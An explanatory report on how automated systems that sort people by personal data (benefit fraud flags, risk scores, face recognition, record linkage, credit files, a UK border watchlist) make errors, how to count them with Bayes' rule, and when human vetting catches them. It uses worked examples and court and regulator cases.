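# Error rates and human vetting when automated systems sort personal data in high-stakes decisions

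## How automated sorting of personal data works and how its errors are counted

Automated sorting is the use of software to divide people into groups by matching, scoring or classifying their records. Benefit agencies use it to find overpayments, police forces use it to look for suspects, and employers use it to shortlist job applicants. A flag is an output that marks a person for action or investigation. Any system that sorts people in large numbers will flag some of them wrongly, even if its average performance is good. How much a wrong flag harms a person depends a great deal on whether someone with the power to stop the process checks it before anyone acts on it.

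### One claim, from database entry to appeal

Joan Mercer, an invented claimant, works irregular shifts in a school kitchen and receives a housing benefit that tops up her wages. The benefit agency holds her name, date of birth, address and declared earnings. The tax office sends the agency a file of the wages employers report paying.

Things can go wrong before any matching starts. A clerk mistypes her date of birth, or the agency keeps an address she left last year. Such slips look minor, but the same process runs over everybody's records. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in draft guidance, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), that errors such as out-of-date data "can scale quickly". (ADM is automated decision-making.)

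The software then looks for Joan in the tax file. Deciding whether entries in two databases belong to the same person is called record linkage. It can wrongly match Joan to another J. Mercer who earns far more, or miss her own entry because her employer used her maiden name. Even if the software finds the right entry, the rule that compares the two incomes can still be flawed. If it spreads her yearly pay evenly over twelve months, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with claimants' incomes, extra work in the autumn makes it look as though she hid earnings in the spring.

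An agency that scores people instead of matching them has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags someone. A lower threshold catches more real overpayments but also flags more people like Joan.

A flag on a person's file means only that two numbers differ, or that the person resembles people who were overpaid, but the caseworker's screen may label it "suspected fraud". For this reason, the ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) asks organisations to label such outputs in their records as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts".

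A caseworker then reviews the flagged case. He will probably notice that a person was wrongly flagged for hiding income if he has her payslips, twenty minutes and the power to close the case, but probably not if he has a queue of two hundred files and a button marked "confirm". He can also make the opposite error and clear somebody who did hide income.

The decision comes after that and has its own errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An agency could be right that Joan received too much and still get the debt wrong, or add a fraud penalty when she had only submitted a form late.

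Then the payment stops. The letter goes to Joan's old address, and she misses her rent, which her landlord still expects. If the agency has already passed the debt to a collector, the collector may not receive a later correction to the agency's records. Joan can appeal if she learns of the decision in time and can still find the payslips. The tribunal can also make mistakes, and some people in her position will pay the debt without appealing.

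### Four kinds of system

The source of errors depends on the software. The simplest kind applies fixed rules or matches data, and does not learn from past cases. For example, someone decides in advance that a gap of a certain size between two income figures triggers a flag. The program applies this rule to everyone in the same way, so a bad rule produces the same wrong result for every person in the same situation.

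Automated decision-making can run entirely on predefined rules, according to guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Many of the famous failures, including Robodebt, involved rule-based systems of this kind, so it is a mistake to label them all "AI".

Developers create a learned risk score by giving a model old files with known outcomes. The model learns which features were associated with an outcome such as fraud, then assigns each new file a number. Police in Durham, England, used such a model, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), to sort people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. A score can mislead even when the data has no typing errors and the software has no bugs, because an innocent person may resemble past fraudsters on paper. The ICO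 says predictive profiling always has a margin of error. Scores also become less accurate when the population changes or people adapt to the system, which engineers call drift.

Biometric search compares people's physical features. Face recognition software turns a photograph into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for every photograph in a gallery, and returns the closest candidates. There is nearly always a closest candidate, so if the man on the security camera is not in the gallery, every name the software returns is wrong. A lookalike then avoids a false match only if the similarity threshold excludes him or a careful officer rejects the result.

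Language models, the newest of the four, generate text by prediction, and organisations use them to summarise files, pull out facts or rank applicants. They can misread the dates on a CV or credit Joan with a job that appears nowhere in her file. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* warns that a fluent, coherent recommendation also reduces the effort a reader puts into finding another interpretation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that models' rates of invented statements have been falling and should be compared with the rates of false statements by officials, which it says are probably higher than people expect. That comparison is fair, but it requires measuring both rates on the same files rather than supposing what the officials' rate is.

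Lists of scandals mix these kinds together. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) collects 61 cases in which government bodies, and in a few instances vendors, cancelled, paused or banned automated systems. The cases include Robodebt, HART and 16 agencies that gave up face recognition. Doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 of the 61. But many of the face recognition cases were bans that the researchers coded as pre-emptive, so they are not evidence of errors in use. The collection also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because without public registers nobody knows how many systems were running.

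### The two-by-two table

Statisticians count the errors of all four kinds with the same table, which compares what the system did with what was true. For Joan's agency, the question is whether a person received more benefit than the rules allow.

| | Has the property | Does not have the property |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

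Joan is a false positive because the system flagged her even though she received the right amount. A false negative is a claimant who was overpaid but whom the system did not flag. Every common measure of error is a ratio of the counts in the table's cells, where N is the total number of people in the table.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | Share of the whole population that has the property |
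| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of people without the property whom the system flags |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of people with the property whom the system misses |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of people with the property whom the system finds |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | Share of flags that are wrong |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flags that are right |
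| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | Share of all people whom the system sorts correctly |
| Overall error rate | (FP + FN) / N | Share of all people whom the system sorts wrongly |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are the two error rates people most often confuse. Both start with the number of claimants who were wrongly flagged. The false positive rate divides that number by all claimants who were paid correctly, and the false discovery rate divides it by all claimants who were flagged. When incorrect payments are rare, the false positive rate can be far lower than the false discovery rate, so a vendor can quote a tiny false positive rate for a system whose flags are mostly wrong.

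Accuracy can be misleading when one category is much more common than the other. The ICO gives the example of an inbox in which 90% of the mail is spam. A filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but useless. In benefits, the cases being sought may instead be the rare ones. If few claimants are overpaid, a program that never flags anyone has a high accuracy, equal to one minus the proportion overpaid, but finds no overpayments.

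The overall error rate is just one minus accuracy, and it breaks down like this:

overall error rate = base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The same software can have different overall error rates in two towns only because overpayment is more common in one of them. The overall rate also counts a missed overpayment the same as a wrongly stopped benefit. In press releases and court filings, "error rate" may mean this rate or any of three others in the table, so the number is hard to interpret without its denominator.

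Whether a false positive or a false negative harms the individual depends on what the flag does. In fraud detection, the harm comes from false positives, which flag innocent people. When software picks candidates for interview, a qualified applicant who is wrongly screened out is a false negative and never hears back.

Filling in the table requires knowing which claimants were sorted correctly, and often nobody knows. Investigators tend to examine only the people the system flagged, which fills the top row and leaves the bottom row blank. The agency can then estimate its false discovery rate, but it can't reliably estimate how many cases it missed unless it also checks a random sample of unflagged claimants. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because outcomes are visible only for people who were treated in a certain way. The top row is also unreliable if the agency counts every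 uncontested flag as "confirmed".

The share of appeals won is a different quantity again. Let F be the share of adverse decisions that are wrong, a the chance that a wrongly treated person appeals, and b the chance that a rightly treated person does. If the tribunal never errs, then:

share of appeals won = F × a / (F × a + (1 − F) × b)

The share of appeals won equals the share of decisions that were wrong only when wrongly and correctly judged people appeal at the same rate. It overstates the share of wrong decisions if people who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal, and understates it if most wronged people are too ill, poor or frightened to file. Real tribunals also err, and they sometimes overturn a decision because of new evidence that the agency never had. The share of wrong decisions also differs from the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong,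 whenever caseworkers dismiss some flags before a decision is made.

Human reviewers' performance needs to be measured separately from the software's. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-benefit programme, sets three separate rates at 80%: the chance that software flags a detectable payment error, the share of flags that are real errors, and the chance that a reviewer corrects a real error. When staff reviewed only what the AI had flagged, lowering either the detection rate or the reviewers' success rate alone to 60% left 17 jurisdictions reaching the study's target. These rates are assumptions, so they don't show how good actual reviewers are, but the results suggest that measuring staff is about as important for an agency as measuring its software.

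### Vetting, nominal review and appeal

Vetting is a check by a person who has the time, evidence and authority to stop an action before it takes effect. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) requires "meaningful" human involvement to come before an organisation applies the decision to a person, while the reviewer can still change it. It also rules out occasional spot checks, because they leave some people without a check.

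The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift, a job description that explicitly mentions overriding the system (departing from its recommendation), and a second independent reviewer for decisions with legal effects. It also says that a system should not be in use yet if reviewers must often step in to prevent harm.

Nominal review is sign-off by a person who lacks the time, evidence or authority to disagree. It can look identical to vetting in a log file. When the ICO examined recruitment tools, most employers told it that their managers made the decisions and the software only helped, but the ICO found otherwise. In one case study in its *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager had been trained to review every candidate's score, but she concentrated on the "green" ones and only glanced at the "red" ones before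 rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated, even though she vetted the successful candidate in the same hiring round.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes monitoring override rates to check whether officials are reviewing the system's decisions, since an official who never overrides the system, or seems to do so at random, is probably not reviewing anything. A low rate is a useful warning sign but ambiguous on its own, because a very good system would give a conscientious reviewer little to override. The EDPS checklist has a more direct test, which is to add deliberately wrong cases to the queue and record how many the reviewers catch.

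Even under good conditions, reviewers can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it fails to report. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a formal definition that describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. Joan's caseworker commits an error of commission if he follows a flag and stops her benefit even though payslips in her file clear her. He commits an error of omission if he lets an obvious overpayment through because no flag appeared.

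Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, summarise earlier reviews that link automation bias to workload, time pressure and outputs that are hard to verify. They consider mental overload and trust in the system the most important factors. Higher accuracy can make the bias worse, since people stop checking a system that is usually right.

Automation bias and nominal review often occur together, but they call for different remedies. In nominal review, a caseworker may distrust a flag but sign it anyway because his manager allows him only three minutes. More time helps him, but it may do little for a caseworker with automation bias, who believes the flag even when he has all afternoon to check it and full authority to overrule it.

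An appeal reviewer may have everything a vetting officer needs, but an appeal happens after the decision and usually after the harm. An older ICO blog post, citing European guidance, says that whoever reviews a contested decision must have the authority to change it and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. Even a review that met this demanding standard would have come too late to keep Joan from missing her rent. Appeals also correct only the cases that people bring, whereas vetting covers everyone the system flags.

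### What makes a decision high-stakes

Under the ICO draft, a decision is significant if it has a legal effect, such as refusing a benefit or issuing a fine, or a similarly serious effect on someone's money, job, health or housing. The severity of the same decision can vary from person to person. A frozen bank account is an irritation to someone with savings elsewhere but can be ruinous for someone without them.

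Whether a harm can be reversed matters separately from its size. An agency can repay Joan's missing benefit with one transfer, but it cannot undo an eviction, a night in a cell or an operation that came too late. A decision that risks a moderate but irreversible harm may deserve more vetting beforehand than one that risks a larger loss the agency can refund within days.

The harm from an error also depends on who bears the burden of proof, even when the software and its false positive rate are the same. If the agency must show that Joan was overpaid before it stops her payments, it has to investigate a doubtful match. If it may stop the payments first and leave her to prove the match wrong, she loses her rent money and has to find pay records from years ago to contest a calculation she may never have seen.

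## What probability theory predicts about wrong flags and about checking them

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the share of a system's flags that are wrong. It also predicts how much a human check will help.

### A million claimants

Suppose a benefit agency runs software over 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1% are ineligible, and the software flags 90% of the ineligible claimants and 2% of the eligible ones.

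| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| **Not flagged** | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software sorts 979,200 people correctly, so its accuracy is about 98%. But 19,800 of its 28,800 flags are wrong, a false discovery rate of 69%. There are so many eligible claimants that 2% of them outnumber 90% of the ineligible ones.

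Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the rates alone. If P(A | B) means the probability of A given B, then:

P(ineligible | flagged) = P(flagged | ineligible) × P(ineligible) / P(flagged)

= 0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.31

So a flagged claimant has a 31% chance of being ineligible. A caseworker who has heard that the software "catches 90%" may easily think this chance is 90%, but 90% is the chance that an ineligible claimant gets flagged.

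The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the software runs, the odds that a claimant is ineligible are 1 to 99. A flag is 45 times as likely for an ineligible person as for an eligible one (0.90 / 0.02), so it multiplies the odds by 45, which makes them 45 to 99. Statisticians call this multiplier the Bayes factor. A factor of 45 is strong evidence, but the flag is still probably wrong because the initial odds were so low. With this software, most flags are right only if more than one claimant in 46 is ineligible.

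The same software would therefore have a very different share of wrong flags in other populations. If 10% of people were ineligible, 17% of its flags would be wrong, but if only 0.1% were ineligible, 96% would be wrong. If a vendor tested it on a sample in which half the people were ineligible, only 2% of flags would be wrong, and the vendor could honestly report that figure. The problem is worst when searching a huge roll for something rare, as Texas did when it checked its registered voters for non-citizens.

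### Moving the threshold

When the agency raises its threshold, it misses more ineligible people, and the size of the increase depends on how the scores are spread. If the scores of eligible and ineligible people follow two bell curves of equal width, the 90% and 2% rates fix the distance between the curves, and that distance determines the results at every other threshold.

| Threshold | Ineligible people flagged | Eligible people flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
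|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 6,000 | 990 | 14% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
| Low | 98% | 10% | 9,800 | 99,000 | 91% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 3,000 more ineligible people and adds about six wrong flags for each of them. Lowering it again, from middle to low, finds only another 800 and adds 99 wrong flags for each, so almost everyone newly flagged in the attempt to catch these last cases is innocent.

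The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. If a wrong flag does harm H and a missed case does harm M, the agency minimises total harm by flagging people only when their probability of ineligibility exceeds H / (H + M). For example, if wrongly stopping someone's benefit is three times as bad as missing an overpayment, the agency should flag only people whose probability of ineligibility exceeds 75%.

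H is much smaller if a flag only opens an investigation than if it stops a payment, so an agency that vets its flags properly can justify a lower threshold. But if reviewers later start signing off on flags without checking them, the lower threshold will leave many more wrong flags uncaught.

### Adding a reviewer

The next example uses the middle threshold again, with a caseworker reviewing every flag before the agency acts. He clears 80% of the wrong flags and mistakenly clears 5% of the right ones. A second caseworker, whose review is nominal, also clears 5% of the right flags but only 10% of the wrong ones.

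| | Wrong actions | Right actions | Share of actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 19,800 | 9,000 | 69% |
| Reviewer who clears 80% of wrong flags | 3,960 | 8,550 | 32% |
| Reviewer who clears 10% of wrong flags | 17,820 | 8,550 | 68% |

The first caseworker spares 15,840 people a wrong decision, but almost a third of the agency's actions are still wrong. He would have to clear nearly 98% of the wrong flags to reduce that share to 5%. The nominal reviewer barely changes the share of wrong actions.

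A reviewer's signature is a second piece of evidence that a flag is correct, so Bayes' rule applies to it too. The first caseworker confirms 95% of correct flags and 20% of wrong ones, so a signature from this caseworker multiplies the odds that the flag is correct by 4.75. The nominal reviewer confirms 95% of correct flags and 90% of wrong ones, so his signature multiplies those odds by only 1.06.

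Two careful reviewers in a row would leave only 792 wrong actions, or 9% of the total, if their mistakes were unrelated. But both may make the same mistake on a misleading file, and then the second review helps much less.

The extreme case is a reviewer who sees only the record that produced the flag. The software flagged Joan Mercer, the school kitchen worker, because the tax file shows higher earnings than she declared. Claimants who did hide income have the same gap in their records. The reviewer can't tell her apart from them using only those two figures, so he clears right and wrong flags at the same rate. His review multiplies the odds that a flag is right by exactly one, which leaves them unchanged. If he clears half of all flags, the agency wrongly stops 9,900 people's benefits instead of 19,800, but 69% of its actions are still wrong, and it has let go half of the ineligible people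 it had found.

He needs something the software did not use, such as Joan's payslips or a phone call to the school. *System Errors and Due Process*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, recounts a US case in which police arrested a man named Herring on a warrant that was no longer valid, because nobody had updated the local database. Rereading the entry would not have revealed the error, since the database still listed the warrant. The post argues that due process should include routine testing for such errors, because courts see cases one at a time and officials have little incentive to audit themselves.

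### Twenty minutes or twenty seconds

Reviewing the 28,800 flags at 20 minutes each takes 9,600 hours, a year's work for six people who each spend 1,600 hours on files. At 20 seconds each, the review takes 160 hours, or four weeks for one person, but a caseworker can do little more in 20 seconds than read the software's output.

If the careful reviewer takes 20 minutes per flag and the nominal one takes 20 seconds, the careful one spends 36 minutes for every wrong flag he clears, and the nominal one about five. A manager who looked only at the time per correction would prefer the 20-second review, although it leaves 17,820 people facing a wrong decision, compared with 3,960 under the careful review.

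Workload also depends on the threshold. The low threshold produces 108,800 flags, which would take about 36,000 hours to check at 20 minutes each. If the agency lowers its threshold without hiring anyone, the time available for each check falls from 20 minutes to five, while the share of wrong flags rises from 69% to 91%.

### Matching one file to another

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, set out the classic method of record linkage in *A Theory for Record Linkage*.

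The software compares two entries field by field. For each field, m is the probability that the field agrees when both entries belong to the same person. It is below one because people move house and clerks mistype. The probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the entries belong to different people is u. The ratio m/u is the Bayes factor for an agreement. Documentation from MoJ Analytical Services, a team at the UK's Ministry of Justice, gives typical values of u as about 0.01% for date of birth in a population whose ages span 30 years, and about 50% for sex. Agreement on date of birth is therefore much stronger evidence of a match than agreement on sex, which is almost no evidence at all.

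Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, called the match weight:

match weight = log₂(λ / (1 − λ)) + log₂(m₁/u₁) + log₂(m₂/u₂) + …

Here λ is the chance that two entries picked at random belong to the same person. When the two entries differ in a field, (1 − m) / (1 − u) replaces m/u, which normally lowers the total.

Suppose the agency looks for Joan in a tax file of 1,000,000 people. One person in 100,000 shares her full name, and both name and date of birth agree in 95% of true matches.

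| Evidence | Weight | Running total | Chance that it is Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | −19.9 | −19.9 | 0.0001% |
| Name agrees | +16.5 | −3.4 | 9% |
| Date of birth also agrees | +13.2 | +9.8 | 99.9% |
| Date of birth disagrees instead | −4.3 | −7.7 | 0.5% |

A match on name alone is wrong about nine times in ten, because the file holds around ten other Joan Mercers. Checking her date of birth shows almost conclusively whether the match is right.

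Fellegi and Sunter's formulas give rarer names more weight, and Winkler notes in *Frequency-Based Matching in the Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage* that a rare surname distinguishes people better than a common one. Software that gives all matching names the same weight will make most of its false matches among people with common names.

Adding up the weights is only valid if the fields are independent, meaning that a chance agreement on one doesn't make a chance agreement on another more likely. Relatives often violate this assumption. A father and son may share a name and an address, and twins share a surname and a date of birth. The sum then overstates the evidence for a match, and the software can assign very high confidence to a match with the wrong relative.

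The software links two entries if their score is above an upper threshold and rejects the link if it is below a lower one. A clerk reviews the pairs in between, which are called "possible links". According to LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*, the rule keeps this middle group as small as possible for chosen limits on the two kinds of error. Fellegi and Sunter wanted it small because manual work was expensive. They also noted that an organisation willing to tolerate more errors could do without the group entirely. The software would then decide the pairs that are still doubtful.

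Those error limits apply to pairs of entries, so even a tiny error rate can produce many mistakes. Two files of 100,000 entries each make 10 billion pairs, of which at most 100,000 are true matches if neither file contains duplicates. If the software links one in a million non-matching pairs, it makes about 10,000 wrong links. In practice, software compares entries only within blocks, such as people with the same postcode. This reduces the number of comparisons but misses the match for anyone whose postcode is wrong in one file.

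Clerks are not necessarily better than software at matching records. *Record Linkage*, a set of seminar slides from the Basque statistics office, Eustat, compares a matching exercise done entirely by hand with two later, mostly computerised ones. The manual exercise took 3,000 clerks six months and had a false match rate of 5%. In 1990 the computer matched 75% of the records, 200 clerks handled the work in six weeks, and the false match rate was 0.2%. Better data may explain some of the improvement, but the figures are consistent with a sensible division of labour, in which software handles the easy pairs and a few people have time for the hard ones.

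### Matching on names alone: TransUnion v. Ramirez

In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies, began selling an alert that told businesses when a customer's name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Doing business with anyone on the list is generally illegal. The software matched data and did not use a learned model. By 2011 it flagged anyone who had the same first and last names as a listed person, and according to the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) it compared nothing else.

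In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealership ran a credit check, and a salesman refused to sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife had to buy the car in her own name. The Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), the appeal ruling a year before the Supreme Court's, describes the credit report. It gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 and listed the two men he supposedly matched, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. The salesman had the evidence to clear Ramirez on the same page as the alert but refused to look into it further.

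His refusal made commercial sense, because a sale to someone on the list could bring a harsh fine, while turning Ramirez away risked one sale. TransUnion told Ramirez by letter that financial institutions were supposed to verify possible matches, which left the vetting to people who had strong reasons to refuse a doubtful sale. Plaintiff Magazine, a trade magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the dealership had submitted Ramirez's date of birth, Social Security number and address, but that TransUnion checked only his name.

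The company knew about the problem. In 2005 another consumer, Sandra Cortez, sued after the software matched her to a woman 27 years younger, and she won. In October 2010 Treasury officials warned TransUnion that a product without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent consumers. TransUnion started writing "potential match" instead of "match" and required names to agree exactly. According to the Ninth Circuit, this cut the false positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%, but the company could not show that any alert it had sold was correct.

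When the base rate is very low, a large drop in the error rate can still leave almost every alert wrong. Suppose that one credit applicant in a million is on the list, and that the court's figure means the share of everyone else who gets an alert. A 5% rate then produces about 50,000 wrong alerts for each right one, and a 0.5% rate produces about 5,000. The lower rate spares 45,000 people per million applicants, but more than 99.9% of alerts are still wrong. Comparing birth dates would have prevented far more wrong alerts, and TransUnion already used at least one identifier besides the name for its other data, such as tax liens.

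Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters during about seven months of 2011. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which the appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a business could sue for damages over the inaccurate alerts. It compared the other 6,332 files to a defamatory letter written and then left in a desk drawer. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that TransUnion had broken a duty it owed to each person individually, and that this had long been enough to bring a case. Under the majority's ruling, someone with a wrong flag in a private company's database generally cannot claim damages in federal court until the flag has caused concrete harm, even if the company broke the law by creating it.

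A ruling from the Southern District of California describes a similar, later suit by a man who alleged that a credit report had matched him to a suspected drug trafficker with a different name, birth date and address.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Applying Bayes' rule to flags assumes that the software is built to detect the property the organisation cares about. Often nobody has recorded that property, so developers train the model on a proxy, a related property that is easier to measure.

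*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The score was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. The US health system spends less on Black patients, partly because they have less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because a flag brought help, the score harmed the patients (false negatives) it wrongly failed to flag.

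An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. The model predicted costs accurately, according to later slides on the study, published by the US insurer SCAN Health Plan. If auditors define a "true positive" as a patient who turned out to be expensive, the two-by-two table will show good results. The obvious remedy is to predict illness instead, but medical records may undercount active chronic conditions, the slides' measure of health, in people who rarely see a doctor.

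The benefit agency could have the same problem. Suppose it counts people as "ineligible" if an earlier investigation said so, and 20% of those findings were mistaken. About 1,800 of the 9,000 flags it records as right would be wrong, and its real false discovery rate would be 75% instead of 69%. The agency couldn't detect this from its own table, and reviewers who check flags against the old findings would repeat the mistakes.

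### How predictable are individual lives?

In the million-claimant example, the software separates the two groups very well. That assumption may be realistic when software checks whether two income figures agree, but it is much less certain when an agency wants to predict what will happen to a family.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, put this to an unusually large test, the Fragile Families Challenge. In 2017, 160 teams received data on 4,242 US families, with 12,942 variables for each, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job. The teams saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had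 held back:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average of the training data. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. For a yes-or-no outcome such as eviction, if a model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that events it rates at 30% happen 30% of the time, R² equals the average probability it gives to people who experience the event minus the average it gives to everyone else. With an R² of 0.05, such a model would have given evicted families a predicted risk only five percentage points higher, on average, than families who kept their homes.

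A benchmark model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and they all tended to fail on the same families. For eviction, job loss and job training, the largest errors were on families that had experienced the event, the ones an agency would want to find.

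Salganik and colleagues tested six outcomes from one study, and they caution that predictability could differ with other outcomes, shorter time gaps or government records. The models are also nine years old, and newer ones might predict better from the same data. Still, the agreement among such different methods suggests that much of what decided these outcomes was not in the data. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model predicts better than a simple one, or an expert, before paying for it.

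Forecasts also leave a reviewer with less to check. A caseworker can clear Joan of hiding income because a payslip shows what she earned. But if the software flags a family as likely to face eviction next year, no document can prove the flag wrong today. The caseworker can correct errors in the family's file and add facts the model lacked, but beyond that he is making his own forecast of outcomes that 160 teams with thousands of variables could hardly predict.

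## Accuracy tests of records, face recognition and language models

The million-claimant example used assumed error rates for the software. In practice, testers have to measure these rates, usually by testing one component before any decision about a person or separately from it. The same software can have very different error rates depending on whether testers count errors per person, per record, per comparison or per document.

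### Credit files

Three national credit bureaus keep files on about 200 million Americans, using data from roughly 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and public offices. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a national study of how accurate those files were. Its 2015 follow-up, *Report to Congress Under Section 319*, describes the method. Researchers picked 1,001 consumers at random, and each reviewed their three credit reports with a trained helper. Anyone who found a mistake that might affect their credit score could dispute it through the normal legal process. The researchers then pulled the reports again to see what had changed.

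| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged at least one potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

Any of these figures could appear in a headline as "the error rate of credit reports". The 5% figure is the closest to measuring harm, since a better tier can mean a cheaper car loan. If the sample was representative, it corresponds to about ten million people. Most of the score changes were small, under 20 points for more than half of the 129 people. The share of individual entries that were wrong must also have been far below 26%, because each person had three reports, each of which can hold many entries.

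The FTC counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report after a dispute, so the count relied on the bureau's judgment of its own files. A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 people whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original information was right, while 84 still believed something was wrong, and half of those 84 planned to give up. The 21% figure could therefore be too low. It also mostly leaves out mistakes in the consumer's favour, which few people would bother to dispute. Corrections tended to last, and only two of 202 people had a deleted item reappear within the year.

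Some of the errors start with record linkage. Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped, so the bureaus also compare details such as names, addresses and birth dates. They join two records with different Social Security numbers if the other details match closely enough, much as Fellegi and Sunter's method would.

Newer evidence is weaker. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* describes a survey in which the magazine publisher and the nonprofit WorkMoney asked volunteers in February 2024 to check their own credit files. According to Money Talks News' *Credit Report Errors Are More Common Than You Might Think*, about 3,200 of the 4,300 participants obtained their reports, 44% found an error, and 27% found a serious one. The 27% is close to the FTC's 26% but doesn't confirm it, since the volunteers chose to take part, perhaps because they already suspected a problem, and reported the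 errors themselves in a short survey.

Credit-reporting complaints to the US consumer finance regulator rose from about 70,000 a month in January 2023 to more than 460,000 a month in October 2025, according to *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin. But these counts depend on how many people complain and how often, as well as on how many files are wrong. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found that TransUnion and Experian had sharply cut the share of complaints they resolved in customers' favour. By October 2025, TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before.

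This creates a problem for anyone who wants to repeat the FTC study, because if a bureau concedes fewer disputes, the number of "confirmed" errors falls even if the files are just as inaccurate as before. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, still relied on the 2012 study in a June 2026 issue brief, which said that one in five consumers has a "verified" error (NCLC, 2026), though "changed after a dispute" would be more exact.

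### A border watchlist that officers could not correct

On 2 October 2024 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, switched to a new border system called Helios. It lets officers search existing records in separately maintained watchlist systems, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*. The failure concerned how staff corrected those records.

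Under the old system, a dedicated team fixed mistakes in real time. Under Helios, only the owner of the original record could fix it, and officers had no dedicated way to report errors. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, published in November 2026, reports that managers told staff to leave personal information out of error reports, which made it "virtually impossible" to explain whose record needed correcting. It also reports that in the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records.

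The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting form on 25 October 2025, more than a year after launch. By March 2026 staff had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. If each incident concerned one record, staff were right in about three out of four reports.

Calculating an error rate for Helios from these numbers would also require the total number of records in the watchlists. The numbers reflect bad records more than missing ones, because an officer can notice a bad record when it stops a traveller who is plainly the wrong person, but nobody files a report when a dangerous person who isn't on the list walks through.

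The harm is also hard to count. The ICO's release says both that inaccurate information "led to" people being wrongly detained for extra checks and that the failings had the "potential" to do so. Infosecurity Magazine reports that uncorrected records did lead to wrongful stops. No affected traveller had complained to the Home Office, but the ICO suggested this may be because the department never told them the real reason for the stop. A lack of complaints is very poor evidence of accuracy if the people affected don't know an error occurred.

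Helios also shows how a good check can leave the underlying problem unsolved. A careful officer may realise within minutes that the traveller isn't the person on the list and let her go. But if he can't get the record corrected, she can be stopped again on her next trip, and her release will depend on the next officer being as careful.

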